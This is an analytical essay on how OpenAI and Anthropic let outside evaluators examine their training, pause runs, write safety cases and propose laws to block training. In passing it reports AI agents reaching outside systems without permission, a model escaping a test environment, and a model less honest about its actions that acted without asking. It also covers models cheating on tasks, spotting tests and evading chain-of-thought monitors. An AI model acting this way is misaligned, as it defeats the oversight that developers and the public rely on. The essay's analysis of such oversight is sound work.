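OpenAI signed its first agreements two months after Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access", which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints and conversations with researchers. Each evaluator gets only the parts relevant to its task. The details below come from the announcements that thezvi quotes.

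| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed questions |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
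| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of alignment tests made after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has the most detailed brief. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to examine because each could be false in a specific way. For instance, a training record of a model being rewarded for disabling a monitor would count against the first claim, even if the finished model behaved perfectly in tests.

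Within its run, METR can also set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring data. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents.

Goodfire's role is harder to call independent review. thezvi thinks it looks like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire prepares its findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a specialist supplier than an auditor.

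Apollo's terms are the clearest example of how an agreement can give evaluators deep access and still leave the developer in control. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
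| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Power to delay training | None announced | None announced |

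The most unusual rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down an experiment. To publish this, Apollo would need more than her word. It could look for a gap in the monitoring records, if its access covers that weekend, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

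OpenAI has a fair reason to want attestation, since an employee can misremember an event or misdescribe another team's work, and an evaluator should not publish gossip as fact. But the rule gives the company a say over evidence that may embarrass it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI. The engineer's managers might therefore work out who had spoken. METR had asked in October for private interviews with staff, which would address this problem better than attestation does.

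### Three dismissals

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. Two of the three believe they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators.

These accounts may describe the same conduct. A company that gives outsiders access to secrets must be able to enforce limits on what its staff tell them, and a well-meaning employee can break those limits. If the rules are vague or strict enough, a company can also treat ordinary cooperation with an evaluator as a leak. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what information the researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. thezvi does not claim to know whether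 the dismissals were justified, but thinks that either way they may discourage others from talking to evaluators.

He is probably right about the effect. An employee who is unsure what she may say to Apollo now has a strong reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff exactly what they may discuss and promising not to punish good-faith mistakes, since the open letter's protection from retaliation would do little if it covered evaluators but not the people they interview.

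### The pledge and the "first phase"

All three dismissed researchers consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week. Since Altman had already made a public commitment, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and he says nobody had a good answer.

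thezvi agrees with them. He points out that the projects are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Nathan Calvin, another critic, calls METR's project "extremely narrow". Both men nevertheless welcome the agreements as a first step, and thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of partners.

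OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and expects further embedded projects. It says this kind of work has no standard rules yet, and that it developed its own with advice from the evaluators. It also says the projects support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds this plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

OpenAI gave METR only one training run to examine, though it knew METR about as well as Anthropic did. METR has worked with OpenAI on model evaluations since GPT-4 and had just spent weeks inside the company. It is reasonable to start small with an unfamiliar evaluator, as Anthropic does with its lowest tier, but that explains little about METR's case. The critics are therefore right that OpenAI had not done "the same" as Anthropic by the end of November. Whether it has abandoned the pledge is a separate question,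 and the next round of agreements will be better evidence on it than any interpretation of the first.

The standards that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 help show how much remains to be done. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies must keep some details confidential, so they want experts to examine those details on the public's behalf. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

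OpenAI's projects are near the lower end of that scale, since they last weeks or months and the company helps choose what the evaluators see. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to continuous verification, but METR would still struggle to catch determined deception, because six people cannot read everything and a company could keep its most sensitive discussions away from them. Evaluators can also receive incomplete records without any intent to deceive, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation, where the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only because they had noticed that something was missing.

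OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first project with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. In it, Transluce would study how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would begin to fill the gap that thezvi identified. The announced plan does not include studying whether a bad result ever stops OpenAI from starting the next training run. METR may find something alarming in the largest reinforcement learning run, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for METR's report before starting a larger one.

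## Training runs held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026. Their own managers made every decision in the table below, and no one outside the companies had the power to require, approve or overrule those decisions.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
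| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, starting in September |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November |
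| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training ends, as a trial |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents had reached outside systems without permission.

### OpenAI's August pauses

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Early tests suggested that the model might be "critical" for hacking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had long said it would halt development at that level until it had suitable safeguards, so this pause, unlike most, had a trigger that the company had written down in advance.

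Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff used the time to secure the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend monitoring. The company had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. RL tasks often need such tools, so this restriction alone would have halted a lot of training. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

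The largest planned run took longer to restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wanted to use them to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Asking for more evidence first is sensible, but only OpenAI could decide when it had enough.

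OpenAI said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but gave no figure. It said the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to changing its weights). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for this. The extra cost continues after training resumes, so it may eventually exceed the cost of the two-week pause.

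As part of the monitoring, staff are also expected to pause the affected activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule covers all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It can halt a single workload quickly, but it does not specify when the company should stop training stronger models altogether.

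The visiting researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested one of the safeguards, the monitoring system, that summer, but it was not their job to decide whether training should stop or restart. The public learned about the two-week pause from OpenAI, apparently after it ended, and could not check what had stopped.

OpenAI could also have acted sooner. Months before the July attack, two employees emailed executives to say nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, they were told that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but The New York Times, which first reported the story, had seen the messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move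 faster" on security. The August pause therefore looks partly like overdue security work, which the company could probably have done more easily in the spring.

### Pachocki on slowing down "as needed"

Nine days after the large run restarted, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime, he wrote, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

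He was worried mainly about monitoring. OpenAI relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. If training rewards only the result and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Pachocki listed three reasons why OpenAI could rely on this less and less:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
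- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world needs them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular and somewhat at odds with the call for a slowdown. That is a little harsh, since someone can state the best case for speed and still think caution should win, and Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. But every developer can point to the others as a reason to build stronger defences, so developers can keep making this argument for as long as the race continues. Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because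 he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

The essay's larger weakness is the phrase "as needed", which commits OpenAI to little more than "at some point" did in 2023. Pachocki names no result that would make OpenAI stop a run or let it restart, and Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, says that the plan needs specifics. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) points out that he announced no immediate slowdown. The Next Web observes that OpenAI had begun shipping GPT-6 Astra only three days earlier.

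He could have drawn a condition from his own argument. OpenAI might, for example, give models tasks that tempt them to cheat and measure how often its monitors detect the cheating from the models' written reasoning. It could promise to stop scaling if the rate fell below 95% and to resume when it recovered. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least ask for the latest measurement. Altman and Brockman later moved in this direction by proposing that all labs pass a first safety check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, notes that they left open the exact threshold and how to pass.

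### The September pause

Within weeks, OpenAI had to decide what "as needed" meant. After an incident on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Associated Press had reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met this condition. The embedded evaluators signed their agreements in November, after the pause had ended.

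Altman and Brockman said this pause hurt their company competitively, but there is no public figure for that either. A developer that stops for 11 days does not necessarily fall 11 days behind, because its researchers can use the time to analyse old results or prepare the next experiments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now trains its models. OpenAI thinks the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and it runs them inside several layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, so that staff can find gaps in the isolation. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

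OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, but this was a separate decision about a model that had already been trained. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI for publicly cancelling the release. Altman said on television that the cancellation was a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. Both views can be right. The decision slowed training very little, and OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs.

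### A safety case before an RL run continues

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that are the closest it has come in writing to a rule for when training may continue. The guidelines say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

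The documentation has to cover three kinds of safeguard:

- For alignment training, the team checks that it is not rewarding bad behaviour. AI agents and people review the training tasks, repair those that a model can pass by cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise attempts. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- For containment, staff attack the test environments and the systems around them, using partly trained versions of the model, and close the gaps they find. They keep records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
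- For monitoring, the team needs a system that catches known kinds of misbehaviour and alerts a person on call. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The approval procedure is more unusual. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes it in full. Once the safety case is ready, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

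Suppose a team wants to continue a run and argues that the model now cheats on only 1% of its tasks. The dissent report finds that the model cheats less when it recognises a test, and that it recognises most tests. The team might reply with results from tasks that the model took for real work. If Pachocki, the chief scientist, finds the reply unconvincing, the run stops, even if the other leaders want to continue. He gained this veto three weeks after writing that labs should slow down.

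This veto is a serious check, because one cautious executive can stop a run. OpenAI also wants safety to count in performance reviews, so that a team does not gain by hiding problems. But the guidelines do little to protect a veto that is inconvenient to the rest of the company. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, under a chief executive who can replace them, and some of its executives had recently put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring.

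Outsiders have a smaller role. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors must get enough access to verify it, though this requirement does not specify whether they have to come from outside the company. They have no veto. OpenAI says the work of its November assessors is "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident, which would tell the public about safety cases that failed but not about those that leaders approved too easily.

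The guidelines apply only to RL training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment. Starting with RL lets developers base a safety case on tests of the existing model instead of relying mostly on forecasts. This makes review before training much more workable than it looked in 2023, at least for the RL stage.

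OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November it said that it had introduced safety cases and that they slowed its releases. thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough, but thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented them.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic was more reluctant to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with the tools a model may use and a way of grading it. If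 those weeks came before the post, Anthropic had already slowed part of its training while saying it had no need to. Outsiders had only Anthropic's own account of this pause.

Amodei disclosed the bigger decision on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The two main reasons he gave were to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he said the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. If the improvements are not good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

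The Japanese site Mynavi News gives the most detailed account of what Anthropic did with the time. Over several months, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and it was moving more than 100 others. It began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data, and small-scale research continued.

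The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Eighteen thousand outdated software packages would matter less than a dozen ways to copy the weights. The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up by delaying, because engineers securing a cluster are not making the next model more capable.

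Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because Anthropic can still improve its existing models with RL while pretraining is delayed. OpenAI's safety cases cover RL but not pretraining, so the two companies' main restraints apply to different stages of training.

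The delay is also hard to verify. Measuring it requires the original schedule, which Anthropic had not published, and a company could claim credit for safety when it was waiting for chips or data. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and the staff transfers are evidence against it. METR's embedded team was in a good position to find out, but Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision, not as something its evaluators had requested or approved.

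In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. Over the next nine months, it held back more training than it is known to have held back in the almost two and a half years the promise was in force. This somewhat supports its claim that it would still consider pausing without a pledge, but the public now has no way to predict when it will next hold back training.

Anthropic also held back finished models, postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model and pausing the general release of new ones. Amodei said this had led to "costly delays". Scripps News points out that the company had still released models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. In late September thezvi had urged Anthropic to release nothing new at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. He argued that Anthropic was far enough ahead to do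 this. That lead is also a reason not to give the company too much credit for the pause.

### The 14-day wait

Under Amodei's third measure, Anthropic staff will wait 14 days after a model that advances the frontier finishes training before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic may lengthen it over time. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, took the gap between the two periods as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

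The wait would slow research by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken them a little under 12 with the new one, so they lose just over two days. They would lose a full week only if the new model doubled their speed. The delay therefore grows with the danger the rule addresses, which is sensible, but at present it is probably small.

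The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model before it starts to influence its successors, and it may serve this second purpose better than the first. Two weeks is longer than SecureBio had with Astra, but shorter than many independent evaluations take.

The one exemption lets Anthropic use the model for security and safety research during the 14 days, provided that it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Banning this would be perverse, since the delay exists to make AI safer. But safety research and capability research are hard to separate. Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole, and one of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also turned raw language models into useful assistants. Anthropic decides whether a project qualifies for the exemption,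 and also which models count as advancing the frontier. An evaluator who could see how staff were using a new model would have a reasonable chance of noticing if they interpreted the exemption too broadly.

### Google and the investors

Google kept releasing models while its rivals were pausing. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at or about a day before the end of OpenAI's 11-day pause. 9to5Google described Argon as Google's new frontier model, and Business Today reported that access was restricted at first. Google had also had the kind of problems that led OpenAI to pause. According to DT Next, it had disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and attacked other systems.

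Anthropic's delay was followed by a rise in its share price. The company had raised $81 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, and the price had since fallen below the $83 at which it sold them. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, WPXI reports. A single day's trading proves little, and shareholders may have been relieved that no incident had caused the delay. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that the stock market makes such delays impossible.

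In his essay about slowing AI down, Amodei had mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News, so some investors had evidently read the essay as a warning about how quickly AI could write software.

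## From licences to a power to block training

OpenAI and Anthropic could end any of these delays at will. Their leaders have also asked governments for rules that no company could lift by itself, though their proposals have changed. Altman proposed licences in 2023 and spoke against prior approval in 2025. Amodei backed disclosure laws until June 2026, when he asked for governments to have the power to block releases. Five months later, he wanted them to be able to block training too.

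### Licences and inspectors

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of AI models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy then asked which rules he would write, Altman suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* describes the proposal in similar terms.

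A licence to develop a model would be much stronger than a licence to release one, because a company would need it before training. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said only that independent review before training "may be important" at some point. Altman was now suggesting that Congress require something similar. But before training, the agency would have to rely on the developer's forecast of what the model could do, or use compute as a substitute.

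Six days later, in OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence", Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspection agency alongside their yearly limit on the growth of capability. The agency would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect and audit developers, test whether they met safety standards, and decide how much security a model needed. Individual countries could put parts of this into law before the agency existed.

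The agency would supervise whole efforts, so its inspectors could in principle arrive before a model existed. But OpenAI did not list stopping a training run among the agency's powers, though the list ended with "etc." It said companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should face no licences or audits, but gave no figure for the threshold. OpenAI thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Those systems included GPT-4, its best model at the time, so the agency would apparently have had nothing to inspect at OpenAI in 2023.

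The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a reactor. Governments would have to give an AI agency more authority than this for it to block training runs, and OpenAI did not explain why they would agree.

### Altman on prior approval in 2025

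Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to America's chances in the AI race to follow the EU in creating a heavy-handed process of prior government approval for AI. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

The question was leading, and it misdescribed European law, since the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval before release. Altman could therefore say that he had rejected a broad system of permits for AI, while his 2023 licences would have applied only to the most capable models. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he did not mention an exception for the most capable models, although he had asked senators to license them two years earlier.

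By June 2026 he was again asking for an international body. In a post with Pachocki, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, he wrote that the body should help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had said the week before that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that September.

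The June 2026 proposal revives part of the 2023 plan but sets a less definite limit. Under the 2023 plan, the international organisation would have backed a fixed yearly rate, whereas under the new one it would slow development "when needed", which leaves the member governments to agree on the need each time.

### From disclosure to blocking a release

Anthropic was slower to support binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why the company had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, it expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell exactly how, or which tests and safeguards would work. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report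 serious incidents. Legislators could later use this information to write better rules.

Amodei thought that time had come, mainly because Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and power grids. He now wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

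Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. One of its options is for a government agency to act when it finds any of four failings:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that models already in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

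The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. The failing about time and access is useful because it would let the agency act over a rushed evaluation without first proving that the model was dangerous. An evaluator whose time was cut short, as SecureBio's was with Astra, could complain to the agency.

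None of these remedies stops a training run, so a company barred from deploying its latest model could immediately begin training a stronger one. The comparison with aircraft supports a wider power, since a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly even a prototype with no passengers. Amodei foresaw stricter rules if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than airplanes, but he didn't want to call for them before the evidence justified it.

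Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft was narrower than the June framework in important ways. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

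That test would be almost useless for blocking a training run, because a model that does not exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk, and by the time it poses one, the developer already has the weights. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves, whereas in June Anthropic had suggested exploring licences for evaluators and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

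Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He replies that in politics a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with terms he found unacceptable. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing rules on training but not for letting evaluators certify themselves, because Anthropic had already written down a stricter idea in June.

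### Five principles, and the ones that reach training

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. The table is based on Mynavi News's summary of them.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a frontier training run starts, when internal use starts and at public release; disclosure of serious incidents | The developer must assess a run at the outset |
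| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or by third parties it authorises | An authority can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's | Evaluators can observe a run |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next one | Training may continue, but without the new model's help |
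| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability | An authority can block training or deployment if the model does not meet the standard for its level |

Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the assessment before training would cover alignment, monitoring and security. A developer can give useful information about all three before it has a model, by reporting how often the previous model hid its intentions, how many of those attempts the monitors caught, and who could copy the new weights. No other proposal by the head of a frontier developer comes closer to making OpenAI's February 2023 sentence a legal duty.

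The developer would write this assessment itself. thezvi supports Amodei's call for independent audits of such reports, but asks who would audit them and who would decide what they must contain. He does not see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta could not game if they wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. An assessment also cannot stop a training run by itself. Amodei relies on the authority in his second and fifth principles to do that.

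The authority's job would be easiest when a standard concerned something it could inspect immediately. For example, a standard might require anyone training a model able to replace a research team to use a computing cluster that foreign spies could not easily enter. If a developer forecast that its next model would reach this level, and an auditor found that contractors could still copy files out of the cluster, the authority would forbid the run until the developer fixed the problem. The authority would have to accept the developer's forecast of the model's level, but nobody would have to settle anything else about what the finished model would do.

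Standards for the model itself are harder to apply. A standard might require that a model at that level deceive its overseers in no more than one test out of a thousand, but nobody can run that test before training. The authority could judge by the previous model, or let the run begin and test the checkpoints. The developer would have a reason to forecast a weaker model, since a lower level brings an easier standard. In 2024, *Certified Safe* proposed checking the forecast against the checkpoints. This would make a low forecast riskier, especially if the authority could halt a run that went far beyond what the developer had declared.

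Amodei's fifth principle resembles the rule Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, but someone outside the company would make the decision. Binding American competitors too would remove Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the rule, except with regard to Chinese developers.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this approach would fail even with an honest authority. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If so, an authority that approved models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against standards for a model's behaviour but weaker against standards for security, which experts know how to inspect. An authority could partly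 address the problem by refusing permission whenever the evidence was inconclusive. But it might then approve very little, and Amodei says stopping AI development is undesirable.

### A wait between generations

The wait that Amodei wants the law to require is much longer than Anthropic's own trial, and the responsible agency could extend it. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him as writing that the wait "limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

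A fixed wait after each model generation slows development proportionally more when each generation takes less time to train. An automated laboratory that could train each successor in 30 days would produce about 12 generations a year. A 90-day wait after each one would cut that to three. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit the laboratory to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. A developer that now needs many months for each generation would be slowed much less.

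Four to six generations a year could still mean extremely fast progress if each were a large improvement. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace. The second point is right because the rule limits how often a developer can take a step and leaves the size of each step to the other principles.

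Legislators would also have to define what counts as a much more capable model. If the wait applied only to improvements above a certain size, a developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones and never wait. Measuring the total improvement since the last wait would prevent this. Legislators would need to define when training ends, too, since developers often put a model through further RL runs after they have started using it.

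### What the law already requires

No law in force in Europe or the United States gives a regulator the power Amodei wants over training, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some warning of large training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can calculate this in advance, so the duty may arise before training has finished. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission can fine the developer and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but it does not license training runs. The Act also mainly covers models that reach that market, so most of it may not apply to a model that a company trains purely for its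 own research.

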